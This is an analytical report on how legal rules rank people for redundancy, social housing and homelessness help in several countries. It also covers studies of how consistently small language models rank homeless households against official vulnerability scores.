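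The facts about A to D include nothing about their professional qualities, so we can't tell who would be dismissed first. To see how much the missing information matters, suppose an employer gives one point for each child, one for being a single parent, one for every three full years of service, and three for being disabled or over 50.

| Employee | Family | Service | Difficulty finding work | Total |
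|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |

If all four have equal appraisals, C is dismissed first. If the employer adds between zero and three points for professional qualities, C can overtake A with a better appraisal, and B is dismissed first if A and C get top marks and B gets none. D can't be dismissed first, because D has eight points even with the worst appraisal and C can reach only seven. If the top mark were five, D could also be dismissed first.

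The other choices also affect the ranking. Doubling the points for family would put A first before appraisals are counted. The article doesn't say when an employee becomes "older", so the three points could start at age 55 instead of 50, which would have the same effect.

French administrative and ordinary courts both review these schemes strictly, according to CMS's *Critères d'ordre des licenciements*, a law firm's review of the cases. In one case, the employer's skills criterion failed because it led to the other criteria being left out. An employer who let appraisal marks run from zero to 50 in the scheme above would have much the same problem, even though the scheme would still have a column for every required fact.

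Employers also have to support their scores with evidence. Soulier Avocats' *Licenciements pour motif économique* discusses two January 2023 rulings in which France's Court of Cassation confirmed that judges can't choose the criteria for the employer. But if an employee disputes how the employer applied them, the employer must show the court the objective information behind its choice. An appraisal score from a language model wouldn't meet that requirement by itself.

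### One ranking cannot satisfy all these laws

The table lists who would lose their job under the rules that give a definite answer. It assumes no exemptions or special agreements.

| Rule | One job cut | Two jobs cut | Three jobs cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1990 table | C | A, C | A, C, D |
| Germany, 2000 and 2012 tables | A | A, C | A, C, D |
| Netherlands | A | A, C | A, B, C |
| Sweden | C | A, C | A, C, D |

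A model has to apply the law that governs the case, because one with a fixed view of who deserves protection would rank these four people the same way everywhere. Putting A first would be wrong in Sweden, and putting C first would be wrong in the Netherlands. Better judgement about need wouldn't help, because neither the Swedish nor the Dutch order measures need in any detail.

A tester could easily miss this. When two jobs are cut, as in the middle column, the same two people are dismissed under every rule in the table, so a model that ignored the statute could pass in all three countries. A model that simply favours parents would also pass the one-job case in the Netherlands, because it would dismiss A, the only one of the four without children, which is the correct answer under Dutch law. But it would still dismiss A if D were 44, when D should be dismissed first.

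Two laws may use the same kind of fact differently. The German tables add points for a dependent spouse, which helps B and C but not D. French law gives special consideration to single parents, which helps D. Taylor Wessing's *Checklist for Reducing Staff in China due to Restructuring* (2021) lists employees who are the only earner in a family with elderly or minor dependants among the groups with special protection in mass layoffs. D would probably qualify, but B and C would qualify only if their spouses had no job. The type and length of the employment contract also matter in China. A model therefore needs each law's definition of family as well as the number of children.

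A system also can't determine the applicable law from the employer's address or the contract's choice of law alone. UWV gives the example of an employer in Utrecht who has to cut three of four drivers. The agency driver and the driver past pension age go first. Of the other two, one normally works in the Netherlands and one in Germany. The employer may select the driver who works in the Netherlands for dismissal without comparing length of service, because Dutch dismissal law doesn't apply to the other driver's contract. In another example, a Belgian employer and a sales representative have chosen Belgian law in their contract, but the Dutch selection rules still apply because the representative normally works in the Netherlands.

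## Social housing in England and France: priority classes, local points and waiting time

A council officer in England needs both the national statute and the council's own allocation scheme to rank applicants for social housing. The statute lists groups that must get some preference, and the scheme sets the order. In much of France, groups of municipalities write local points schemes, and a committee decides how far to follow the points. A model that ranks applicants in either country has to apply the local scheme correctly and detect when it conflicts with national law.

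### Five groups with no order between them

Section 166A of the Housing Act 1996, headed *Allocation in accordance with allocation scheme*, requires every English housing authority to have a scheme for deciding who gets a home. The scheme must give "reasonable preference" to five groups:

- homeless people
- people to whom a council already owes certain homelessness duties
- people in insanitary, overcrowded or otherwise unsatisfactory housing
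- people who need to move on medical or welfare grounds, including disability
- people who would face hardship, or cause it to others, if they could not move to a particular part of the district

The Act sets no order between these priority classes. A council may give additional preference to people with urgent needs. It may also consider applicants' means, their local connection and any behaviour that makes them less suitable as tenants. It otherwise largely chooses its own principles, but it may allocate homes only under its scheme.

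Neither age nor the number of children is on the list. A child can matter if the home becomes overcrowded, and old age can matter if frailty gives someone medical grounds to move. Section 166A doesn't mention waiting time either, but many councils use it to rank applicants. According to *Local authority allocation schemes*, guidance from the housing charity Shelter, councils with points schemes often award points for waiting time. Other councils sort applicants into a few bands by level of need, so they must have another rule for choosing between people in the same band.

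### Three applicants for one flat

The House of Lords' *Ahmad, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Newham* (2009) describes the borough's scheme at the time, which ran to more than 110 pages plus appendices. Newham filled about a quarter of its homes by direct offer, for example to people with exceptionally severe needs and tenants giving up larger homes, and advertised the rest for applicants to bid on. About 95 per cent of the advertised homes went to "priority homeseekers", households with at least one member in a preference group. If several of them bid for the same home, the borough gave it to the household that had been a priority homeseeker longest.

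Suppose three invented applicants had wanted the same small flat in 2009:

- a widow of 72 who has become too frail for the stairs in her building
- a parent of 38 with one child, whose landlord is selling their home, and whom the council has accepted a duty to help before they become homeless
- a single worker of 26 on a fixed-term contract, who belongs to none of the five groups

An officer would first have checked whether anyone qualified for a direct offer. A medical condition counted only if it made staying in the home "impossible", or if very serious conditions affected more than one member of the household. None of the three would have qualified. The officer would then have placed the widow and the parent among the priority homeseekers and the worker among the ordinary homeseekers, who received very few homes.

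Finally, the officer would have given the flat to whoever had become a priority homeseeker first. If the widow had become one a year ago and the parent four months ago, the widow would have got it. The child, the widow's age and the degree of her frailty would have made no difference at this stage, nor would any years she had spent on the list before she became frail.

### Mr Ahmad's case

Mr Ahmad, who had chronic depression, lived with his wife and four children in a two-bedroom flat. One child had serious physical disabilities and another had allergies and a behaviour disorder, and each reportedly needed their own bedroom. The family had been on Newham's list since August 1999.

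His lawyer argued that a lawful scheme had to rank people within the preference groups by how serious their needs were and take account of several needs in one household. Newham put almost everyone with a listed need into one category and ranked them by date. He also objected that up to 5 per cent of advertised homes could go to existing tenants who had no listed need and wanted another home of the same size. The High Court and the Court of Appeal agreed with him. Nearly Legal (2009), a housing law blog, called their reasoning "pretty standard stuff", because earlier judgments had also required councils to consider cumulative need.

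The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, unanimously reversed the decision. The Act required schemes to give preference to *groups*, but provided only that a scheme "may" give additional preference to urgent cases and "may" set priorities within the groups. Lord Neuberger reasoned that Parliament would hardly have used "may" for something councils had to do. Parliament had added these provisions in 2002, so the earlier judgments no longer settled the question.

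Ahmad could still win if ranking by date was irrational, but the judges thought it was not, because waiting time is "quantifiable, transparent and hard to manipulate". A finer ranking would cost more, involve more value judgements and require the council to keep reassessing people as their circumstances changed. Baroness Hale added that when a court gives more weight to one family's combination of needs, it gives less to other families who are not in court to argue their case. She suggested that a scheme might be irrational if it put small families ahead of large ones, or favoured those who had waited the shortest time.

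The argument from the wording is hard to answer. The practical arguments depend more on circumstances, and a language model that reread files cheaply could weaken the cost argument. Comparing the needs of a family with a disabled child to those of an overcrowded household would still require value judgements. Lord Neuberger described Newham's method as relatively crude and thought the council might want to reconsider it.

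Under the judgment, a council has wide discretion in writing its scheme, but the person applying it has very little. Newham could lawfully have chosen from schemes that produced a huge range of rankings, but the one it adopted allowed only one correct order for two priority homeseekers bidding for the same flat. A model that moved the Ahmads ahead of a family that had waited longer would have broken the scheme, even if most people would have agreed that the Ahmads needed the flat more. Judges may be swayed by need too, and Lord Neuberger suspected that the Ahmads' living conditions had influenced the lower courts, though he admitted that this might be unfair.

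The barrister Matt Hutchings still calls *Ahmad* the leading case on allocation policies, but two changes to the statute affect its use. Since November 2012, schemes have had to give additional preference to some people with urgent needs and a link to the armed forces, including former members of the regular forces. If the widow were a former soldier with an urgent need, ranking her by date alone would no longer be enough. The judges' reasoning about the 5 per cent quota also depended on the allocation rules covering all tenants who applied for a transfer. Under the current Part 6, reproduced in *Allocation of housing accommodation* (2015), the rules cover these tenants only if they are entitled to reasonable preference.

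### When an English scheme conflicts with the Act

Councils can also decide who may join the register. Hammersmith and Fulham normally excluded homeless people living in suitable long-term temporary accommodation, under a clause that Nearly Legal (2014) reproduces. These people belonged to a preference group but couldn't benefit from that preference without registering. In *R (Jakimaviciute) v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council* (2014), the Court of Appeal held that a council's power to set such rules is subject to its duty to give reasonable preference.

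A model given only the council's scheme would have rejected these applicants while following its instructions perfectly. A model also given the Act might have detected the problem, but comparing the two texts isn't always enough. Shelter's *Local authority duties on preference in housing allocation* explains that a rule may disqualify some people who would otherwise get reasonable preference, but may not exclude most or all of a preference group. If a five-year residence rule excludes 50 of 500 homeless applicants, it may well be lawful, but if it excludes 400 it almost certainly isn't. The wording is the same in both cases, so a model would need figures for the whole register. Even a rule that excludes few people may breach equality law, which government guidance quoted by Doughty Street Chambers tells councils to consider when they set these rules.

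A model could also report conflicts that don't exist. Newham's transfer quota looks like a breach because it let people with no listed need take homes that priority applicants wanted. Baroness Hale accepted it because reasonable preference is not absolute priority and a council may also consider good management of its homes.

A model has less to check under German dismissal law, where points tables weigh the same four facts at every firm. An English council can add its own facts, and the model has to work out whether the law allows them. If it finds a likely conflict, it can't produce the ranking the Act seems to require, because the council isn't allowed to allocate homes outside its scheme. It would have to report the clause and leave the council to get legal advice and, if necessary, change the scheme.

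### France: different points in each area

Social landlords in France made just over 380,000 allocations in 2024 (Hubert, 2025, *Tableau de bord 2024 Attributions de logements sociaux*). The ELAN law of 2018 made scoring compulsory in many areas, and the obligation took effect in September 2021 under *Décret no 2019-1378 du 17 décembre 2019* (Ministère de la Cohésion des territoires, 2019). The same rules must apply to all applications in an area, except that transfers may have their own.

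In France, groups of municipalities write the points schemes for social housing applications together with landlords, the state and other partners. *La cotation de la demande de logement social en Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur* (2026), by Marseille's urban planning agency Agam, reports that 18 of the region's 25 areas required to have a scheme had one by September 2025, four years after the deadline. Every scheme must include 17 national criteria, such as homelessness, disability, domestic violence and an income in the lowest quarter. The groups can also choose from a national list of 38 optional criteria and add up to ten of their own. Local criteria can deduct points, and 17 of the 18 schemes do so if an applicant refuses a suitable home without good reason.

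Local choices can reverse the order of applicants. Suppose the widow, the parent and the worker now apply in both the Durance Luberon Verdon area and Aix-Marseille-Provence, and meet none of the 17 national criteria. All three live in the municipality where they want a flat. The parent and the worker work outside it, at firms with fewer than ten employees. Agam lists the points for both areas.

| Applicant | Durance Luberon Verdon | Aix-Marseille-Provence |
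|---|---|---|
| Widow, 72 | local 70, over 60 30, unsuitable home 50 = **150** | local 80, over 60 70, unsuitable home 70, widowed 60 = **280** |
| Parent, 38 | local 70, single parent 50, landlord selling 30, small firm 40 = **190** | local 80, single parent 70, landlord selling 60 = **210** |
| Worker, 26 | local 70, under 30 50, fixed-term contract 40, small firm 40 = **200** | local 80, under 30 70 = **150** |

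The worker ranks first in Durance Luberon Verdon, which gives many of its points to people in work, and last in Aix-Marseille-Provence, which favours people in difficulty. Young and old applicants get points for their age, but the parent is neither and gets none. Durance Luberon Verdon gives no points for waiting time. Aix-Marseille-Provence gives 45, which would still leave the worker last.

Small errors in the data can also change the ranking. If the worker's employer turned out to have twelve staff, the worker would drop to 160 points and the parent would come first. Landlords told Agam that they could not verify whether someone worked for a small firm.

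Aix-Marseille-Provence also gives 50 points to a "Poulidor", an applicant whom a committee has previously placed second or third. The term refers to Raymond Poulidor, a cyclist famous for finishing second. A model would need records of past committee meetings to score these applicants correctly, but some landlords' software doesn't share them.

### A score that doesn't bind the committee

The score helps people choose the candidates and then the tenant, but the allocation committee makes its own decision. Bordeaux Métropole (2025) also tells applicants that the score doesn't replace an assessment of their situation. Applicants are still entitled to know their score, the criteria and weights, and how others seeking similar homes scored.

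In practice the score matters less than one would expect from the decree. Agam interviewed five landlords, five state offices and two pilot areas, and found that the bodies entitled to propose tenants still mostly chose their three candidates by matching people to the available home. The three weren't necessarily those with the most points. Committees often ranked the candidates before looking at their scores, which they found most useful for breaking ties. All the bodies handled urgent cases, such as domestic violence, outside the scoring system.

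The interviewees also reported that the committee rarely ranked anyone but the highest-scoring candidate first. This is weak evidence that scoring works, because the comparison covers only the three preselected candidates and omits any applicants with more points who never reached the committee.

A developer therefore has to decide whether a model for France should add up the points or rank the three candidates, for whom more than one order may be lawful. Joutard, Portefaix and Aubisse found that low-income households are at a disadvantage in getting social housing, and a model trained to copy past committees could learn to reproduce this pattern.

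### Local ties against a national right

The national criterion with the most points is usually DALO (*droit au logement opposable*), an enforceable right to housing. A mediation commission can recognise a household's right if, for example, it has nowhere to live or has waited abnormally long for an offer. The decree requires local schemes to prioritise these households but doesn't set the number of points. Schemes in Agam's region give DALO between 50 and 150 points, most commonly 100.

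Points for living or working locally can reach 2.2 times the DALO points in Grand Avignon, and three times in Nice and Estérel Côte d'Azur. An outsider with a recognised right to housing could therefore rank below a resident without one. The risk is somewhat smaller than these ratios suggest, because DALO households often meet other national criteria too. In Nice, homelessness alone earns 200 points, twice as many as DALO.

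The regional guidelines allow up to three times as many points for local ties as for DALO, so even Nice's weighting is roughly within that limit. State offices still objected to some schemes, and in several areas they refused to let municipalities use all four optional criteria for local ties. The national housing code also bars denying someone a suitable home solely because they lack a tie to the municipality.

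No points scheme has a written rule refusing outsiders, so a model would have to look for this effect in the results. It could change only where an applicant lives and score the application again. A DALO household dropping from first to second in a near tie wouldn't prove much, since something has to separate similar applicants. But if outsiders kept ranking below residents with much weaker claims under the national criteria, the scheme would deserve a legal check.

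France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, warned in *Le droit au logement opposable* (2022) that scoring carries risks for DALO households. One metropolitan area has avoided the problem by giving DALO 999 points to ensure its "absolute predominance", according to the area's notice, available through the SNE, the national register of housing applications. By comparison, the most that any scheme in Agam's region gives for local ties is 310 points.

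### AI in housing offices

Newham's Domus prototype is the closest English example of AI in social housing allocation, but it matches homeless households with temporary homes. Councils provide these under a different part of the Housing Act, so the reasonable preference rules don't apply to its lists. French news coverage has no obvious example of a social landlord ranking applicants with AI, though landlords may be using it without announcing it.

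Journal de l'Agence's *Il est interdit d'utiliser ChatGPT pour automatiser le tri des profils locataires* (2026) warns private letting agents in France that EU data protection law and OpenAI's terms both rule out fully automated decisions with serious consequences for a person. A social landlord who let a chatbot choose tenants would face the same objection, but using AI to prepare a file for the committee would be easier to defend.

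French landlords could use help with that preparation. Some calculate scores file by file in Excel, and staff often have to enter local criteria by hand. Most of the landlords Agam interviewed check only the legally required documents and otherwise trust what applicants declare. A model could read payslips and tenancy papers without judging anyone's need, but its mistakes could still change who gets a home. In the Durance Luberon Verdon example, if the model missed that the parent works for a small employer, the parent would lose 40 points and be level with the widow.

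## Homelessness services in the United States: language models against the official scores

American communities rank homeless households for scarce housing much as French municipalities rank applicants for social housing. National rules require priorities, and local bodies decide how to set them. More than a thousand communities in North America have used the same questionnaire to rank households. Two studies by one research group tested language models on homeless people's answers to this questionnaire in St. Louis. *Street-Level AI* compared the models' rankings with the official scores. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) then examined whether each model's judgments were consistent with one another.

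### A federal duty to set priorities

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) funds homelessness services through local partnerships of charities, public bodies and others, each known as a Continuum of Care. The federal regulation, reproduced in HUD's *Continuum of Care Program* (2019), requires each partnership to assess people's needs with a standardised tool through a single process, known as coordinated entry. People go through the same assessment whether they first ask for help at a shelter, by phone or from an outreach worker.

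The partnership must also write down how it prioritizes eligible households for three kinds of help. Transitional housing normally lasts up to two years. Rapid rehousing mainly pays part of the rent for a limited time. Permanent supportive housing has no time limit and includes services for people with disabilities.

The regulation doesn't specify who should come first, but a 2017 HUD notice requires communities to prioritise by vulnerability. All Chicago, a local homelessness organisation, tells applicants that the plan must reflect vulnerability and need for services, and that its criteria must be public. Chicago assesses ten times as many households as it houses.

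HUD used to give more detailed guidance for supportive housing. In a 2014 notice, it strongly encouraged communities to start with the people who had the most severe service needs, and criticised landlords who went by order of arrival or picked the tenants "most likely to succeed" (HUD, 2014). HUD's *Withdrawal of Notice on Prioritizing Persons Experiencing Chronic Homelessness* (2025) cancelled the later version of this guidance. San Diego's Regional Task Force on Homelessness says in *New HUD Guidance Recension of Notice on Prioritization of CH* (2026) that the 2017 notice remains in force. Communities therefore still have to rank by vulnerability, but they have more freedom to decide what that means. Federal policy may well change again. The National Homelessness Law Center's *Court strikes down Trump administration's homelessness policies for the fourth time* (2026) reports a ruling from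 November 2026.

### The questionnaire and its score

The questionnaire is the Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool, or VI-SPDAT. Interviewers need little training to use it with a homeless person. The version for single adults has about 35 questions on housing history, health, risks and daily life. For example, interviewers ask how long ago the person last had a stable home, whether they have ever had a head injury and whether they sell their prescribed painkillers. Families and young people have their own versions.

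The answers produce a score, from 0 to 17 for single adults. Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, describe the cut-offs that many communities adopted. A score of 8 or more gave someone priority for permanent supportive housing, 4 to 7 led to rapid rehousing (a temporary rent subsidy), and anyone below 4 could get only services such as a day shelter.

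*Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* reports that White clients in Los Angeles tended to score higher than others. The score depends on clients' own answers, and several questions are about crime, drugs or sex work. Clients who distrust the interviewer can score lower because they withhold this information, which may explain part of the gap.

Researchers also found that the score was a poor measure of vulnerability and a weak predictor of who would become homeless again. Its developer, the consultancy OrgCode, called for alternatives in 2020. Another problem was that the cut-offs did not depend on how many homes were available. In the St. Louis data, 558 of 1,584 households scored in the top band, but only 287 of the 1,584 received any of the three kinds of housing help.

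Los Angeles has since revised the questionnaire and now uses the score to decide who is eligible instead of who comes first. This in effect turns a points scheme into a priority class, and other rules and staff determine the order within it.

### Caseworkers can depart from the score

Political scientists call caseworkers and similar officials "street-level bureaucrats" because these officials decide in practice how a policy applies to each person. In Los Angeles, a few staff in each of eight regions used to match people with vacant homes. They considered the score, what the caseworker knew, and the conditions attached to the home, since some homes are only for veterans or people with HIV. The city's homelessness authority took over matching for permanent supportive housing in July 2024.

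Caseworkers don't always put the most vulnerable people first. *Street-Level AI* recounts an earlier study by three of the same researchers, which found that caseworkers sometimes gave intensive help to less vulnerable households that stood to gain more from it.

Tang and colleagues developed an algorithm with a similar aim. For each person, it estimates how much each kind of help would improve their chance of leaving homelessness, then subtracts an amount that reflects how scarce that help is. It puts the person in the queue for the kind of help with the highest result. Using data from Los Angeles, the researchers estimated that the algorithm would raise exits from homelessness by 5.16 per cent, or about 500 people a year. But it could send a very vulnerable person to a queue for less intensive help because a supportive home would do more for someone else. That may be a good use of the home,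 but it is hard to reconcile with a duty to rank people by vulnerability.

### Ten pairs of households

The first experiment in *Street-Level AI* tested which of these two aims language models pursue. It reused ten pairs of households from a 2022 study in which 458 online workers had played the part of caseworkers. In each pair, one household would get transitional housing and the other a place in an emergency shelter. The researchers put the choice to eight models, including GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two open models with 70 billion parameters. (Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts.)

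Each model made the choice under four conditions:

- It received facts about the households, such as income, disability and number of children.
- It received only a prediction of whether each household would become homeless again within two years, expressed as a low, medium or high risk.
- It received the facts and had to make its own prediction before choosing.
- It received both the facts and the ready-made prediction.

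Each model judged every pair ten times, making 400 choices in total. The researchers calculated the percentage of choices that favoured the lower-risk household, the one more likely to do well. A model that always chose the more vulnerable household would score 0.

With only the facts, each model favoured the vulnerable household in some pairs and the lower-risk one in others, though it usually gave the same answer when it was shown the same pair again. The online workers had behaved similarly. With only the prediction, the models became very consistent, and all eight except GPT-3.5, which scored 6, favoured the household with the *lower* risk. With both, most models moved towards the choices they had made from the prediction alone.

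The models' choices hardly changed when they made their own prediction first, whereas about a third of the online workers had switched from favouring vulnerability to favouring good outcomes after a similar exercise.

Seven models therefore tended to pick the people most likely to succeed, a practice HUD had criticised in 2014. This did not violate the prompt, which described providers as deciding by "household need and available resources" and did not include the rule that the most vulnerable should come first. The test also had only ten pairs, and repeating them shows how stable the answers are but adds no new cases.

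### Building a ranking from pairs

In the second experiment, the researchers had models rank 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people using real assessments from 2021 to 2024. The data were confidential, so they used their own computers to run two small open models, Meta's Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter chat model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Language models are unreliable at ranking hundreds of people at once, so the researchers used pairwise comparisons. They showed the model two households' answers, asked which should get transitional housing, and repeated this for a random 40 per cent of all possible pairs. For single adults, that was about 21,000 of 52,650 pairs. One run of one model took around 181,000 comparisons across all three groups.

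A method called Rank Centrality turned these choices into a ranking. It models a walk that starts at any household and repeatedly moves to another that the model preferred to the current one. The households where the walk spends the most time rank highest. A household therefore gains more from being preferred to a strong rival than to a weak one.

This approach suits the VI-SPDAT because, unlike the order under the Dutch dismissal rule, a household's score doesn't depend on who else is on the list.

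To compare rankings, the researchers used Spearman's rho. It is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, the formula is:

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in position) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose one run ranks five households V, W, X, Y, Z and another ranks them W, V, X, Z, Y. Four households each move one place, so the squared differences add up to 4. Rho is 1 − 24 ÷ 120, or 0.8.

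### Two runs of the same model

The researchers ran each model twice on the same households. The table gives the rho between the two runs, then the rho between each run and the VI-SPDAT score.

| | Llama: run 1 and run 2 | DeepSeek: run 1 and run 2 | Llama and VI-SPDAT | DeepSeek and VI-SPDAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18, −0.19 | 0.12, 0.07 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07, −0.20 | 0.22, 0.17 |
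| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15, −0.16 | 0.06, 0.04 |

DeepSeek's two rankings of the young people had almost nothing in common. Llama's two rankings of the single adults agreed a little more, but still too little to be useful in practice. St. Louis gave intensive help to 68 single adults. If it had instead helped the top 68 in one of Llama's rankings, only about a third of them, by a rough estimate, would also have been in the top 68 of the other.

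The factors behind the models' rankings also seemed to change between runs. The researchers estimated each answer's implied weight from the rankings. For families, living in a car had a very slight effect in Llama's first run and a much stronger effect in the opposite direction in its second. Missing answers were often among the most influential features, although they are little evidence of someone's need.

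### Agreement with the official score

Neither model's rankings closely matched the VI-SPDAT. Llama's tended to correlate negatively with it, and for five of its six rankings the 95 per cent confidence interval lay entirely below zero. A second official score used in St. Louis, which focuses on medical frailty, gave similar results, with rho between −0.03 and 0.16.

Ties in the official score can't explain why the models' rankings were so far from the correct ones. Many households have the same score, so many rankings are equally correct. But when the researchers broke the ties at random ten times for each group, the resulting rankings always agreed with one another at a rho above 0.98, so the correct rankings differed very little.

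The instability between runs is only part of the explanation. As a rule of thumb, the rho between a run and anything else can be no higher than the square root of the rho between two runs. For Llama and the single adults, that limit is about 0.5, well above the actual result of −0.18.

A more important explanation is that the models received people's answers to the questionnaire but not the rule for converting them into points, which they couldn't have worked out from the questions. With about 35 questions and at most 17 points, many answers must share a point or earn none, so even a model that correctly counted each person's problems would have produced a different order.

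The models also had to choose who should get transitional housing, not who was more vulnerable. If Llama favoured households that seemed likely to do well there, as most of the larger models did in the first experiment, its rankings would naturally conflict with a vulnerability score. The study didn't test this.

The experiment therefore measured the models' unguided judgement. It gives good reason not to treat a small model's answer about who deserves a home as a vulnerability ranking. But it doesn't show that a model would ignore the VI-SPDAT's rule if it were given that rule, and computing the score from a completed questionnaire doesn't require a language model.

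### Who received help

Caseworkers also depart from the score, so the models might still have agreed with them. To check, the researchers looked at who had received transitional housing, rapid rehousing or permanent supportive housing.

The comparison used AUC, the probability that a ranking places a randomly chosen household that received help above a randomly chosen household that didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

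| | Received help | VI-SPDAT | Frailty score | Llama | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 68 of 325 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.52, 0.51 |
| Families | 116 of 698 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52, 0.54 | 0.51, 0.54 |
| Young people | 103 of 561 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.51, 0.53 | 0.54, 0.51 |

The VI-SPDAT was somewhat useful for predicting which single adults received help, and Llama was slightly less useful. For families and young people, no method did much better than chance.

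Oddly, Llama tended to rank single adults in the opposite order to the VI-SPDAT, yet both predicted who received help. This could happen if Llama responded to something else that mattered to caseworkers. But all 18 AUC figures are above 0.5, and with rankings this unstable, one would expect at least a few to fall below it by chance. The researchers may have calculated AUC in whichever direction gave the higher value, which would make the models look slightly better than they were.

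Even a perfect vulnerability ranking wouldn't have an AUC of 1 here, because a household gets a home only if a suitable one is free at the right time. A family of six, for example, can't take a studio flat. The results also don't show whether caseworkers departed from the score for good reasons. This matters when training a model on caseworkers' decisions, because they reflect vacancies as well as judgements about need.

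### Contradictions within a run

In the follow-up study, Pokharel and colleagues distinguished inconsistency within a run, where a model's answers contradict each other, from inconsistency between runs, where its ranking changes.

Contradictions within a run appear as circular triads. If a model puts V before W, W before X, and X before V, no ranking of the three fits all its choices. The coefficient of consistency, zeta, measures how common such triads are. The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced it in 1940 to check the reliability of human judges.

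If the model has compared every pair, the number of circular triads follows from how often it preferred each household. For n households, start with the number of possible groups of three, n(n − 1)(n − 2) ÷ 6. Then, for each household that the model preferred s times, subtract s(s − 1) ÷ 2. The result is T, and

zeta = 1 − T ÷ T_max

where T_max is the largest possible number of circular triads. It is n(n² − 1) ÷ 24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4) ÷ 24 if n is even. Zeta is 1 if there are no contradictions and 0 if there are as many as possible.

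With five households there are ten groups of three, and at most five can be circular. The table first shows a model that ranks the households in the order V, W, X, Y, Z without contradiction, then shows what happens when one of its ten pairwise choices is reversed.

| | Times preferred (V, W, X, Y, Z) | Circular triads | Zeta |
|---|---|---|---|
| No choice reversed | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| W before V | 3, 4, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
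| X before V | 3, 3, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Z before V | 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.4 |

Reversing two neighbouring households in the ranking creates no contradiction, because the choices then fit a different ranking. Putting the last household before the first creates three contradictions. A single strange answer therefore lowers zeta more when the two households are very different than when they are similar.

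In a large group, zeta is close to 1 − 4r, where r is the share of sets of three that are circular. If a model picked at random from each pair, about a quarter of the sets of three would be circular and zeta would be about 0.

### Agreement between runs

The study compared runs using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. In the earlier example, the rankings V, W, X, Y, Z and W, V, X, Z, Y agree on eight pairs and disagree on two, so tau is (8 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.6. Rho was 0.8 for the same rankings, and tau is usually lower than rho.

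Zeta measures how consistent a model's choices are within a run, and tau measures how well its rankings agree between runs. A model that followed a new random ranking in each run would have a zeta of 1 and a tau of around 0, while one that repeated exactly the same contradictions in every run would have a low zeta and a tau of 1.

More comparisons can improve tau, but they don't change how often the model contradicts itself, which zeta measures. In a simulation with 30 cases, tau rose from about 0.55 when the researchers used 20 per cent of the pairs to 1 when they used all of them, while zeta stayed at about 0.86 on average. They therefore suggest starting with about 30 cases and comparing all 435 pairs. If zeta is low, the model is unsuitable, but if zeta is high and only tau is low, more comparisons should help.

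### Much steadier rankings from the same model

Pokharel and colleagues used the same St. Louis households and three small models: the Llama model from the first study, a different DeepSeek model, and Qwen2.5-7B from the Chinese company Alibaba. They also had the models rank 500 patients from a Boston emergency department by urgency.

| | Families: zeta, tau | Young people: zeta, tau | Emergency patients: zeta, tau |
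|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.867, 0.880 | 0.917, 0.923 | 0.900, 0.895 |
| DeepSeek | 0.815, 0.885 | 0.851, 0.887 | 0.839, 0.896 |
| Qwen | 0.793, 0.930 | 0.839, 0.925 | 0.819, 0.897 |

Llama's rankings had the fewest contradictions in every population, including single adults, while Qwen's rankings changed least from one run to the next. About one in 19 sets of three families was circular with Qwen (A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A), compared with about one in 30 with Llama.

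However, the difference in tau is often tiny. For young people, Qwen beat Llama by about 0.001, and for emergency patients all three models were within 0.003 of each other. The study ran each model only twice, so such gaps could easily be chance. Only the results for families are clear evidence that a tester might have to choose between the two kinds of consistency. For young people, Llama would be the sensible choice.

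The improvement since the first study is much larger. For single adults, the rank correlation between Llama's two runs in 2025 was a rho of 0.25, which corresponds very roughly to agreement on 58 per cent of pairs. In 2026 it was a tau of 0.90, or agreement on 95 per cent. Both studies used the same model and households and compared 40 per cent of the pairs.

The prompt had changed, though, and now asked directly which household was more vulnerable, defined as more likely to need homelessness services again within two years even after receiving help. It also asked for a short reason, which the researchers found made the answers more consistent. They had revised the prompts several times to improve consistency, and used a setting that makes a model's answers less random. The study doesn't show which change mattered most, but the instability in 2025 clearly wasn't a fixed property of the model.

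### Consistent rankings can still be wrong

A model that ranked households alphabetically would score 1 on both measures. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent. They also didn't set out to test whether the steadier rankings were closer to the VI-SPDAT's. The prompt's definition of vulnerability differs from the VI-SPDAT's scoring rule, so a model could follow the prompt well and still disagree with the score.

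Consistency still matters to the people on the list. If the model chooses household A over B, B over C, and C over A, the order of the three households depends on how the ranking method resolves the contradiction, so an official couldn't give the household in third place a reason based on need.

Contradictions matter less among households with nearly the same claim, because the law may allow either order. We can't tell from the study whether the contradictions it found were of this kind. The researchers found that the share of circular triads stayed about the same as they added households. In a standard statistical model they used for comparison, contradictions arise mostly among households ranked close together and become rarer as the group grows. They concluded that language models make a different kind of error.

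But the smaller groups were random samples from the larger ones, so on average they would have the same share of circular triads whichever households the contradictions involved. A better test would check how far apart the official scores are for the three households in each circular triad.

### The official rule in the prompt

The emergency department test came closer than any other test in the two studies to giving a model an official rule. American hospitals sort patients into five levels of urgency. Patients at level 1 need immediate life-saving treatment, those at level 2 shouldn't wait, and the other three levels depend on how many tests or procedures a stable patient is likely to need. The prompt contained descriptions of all five levels and an instruction to put the patient at the more urgent level first.

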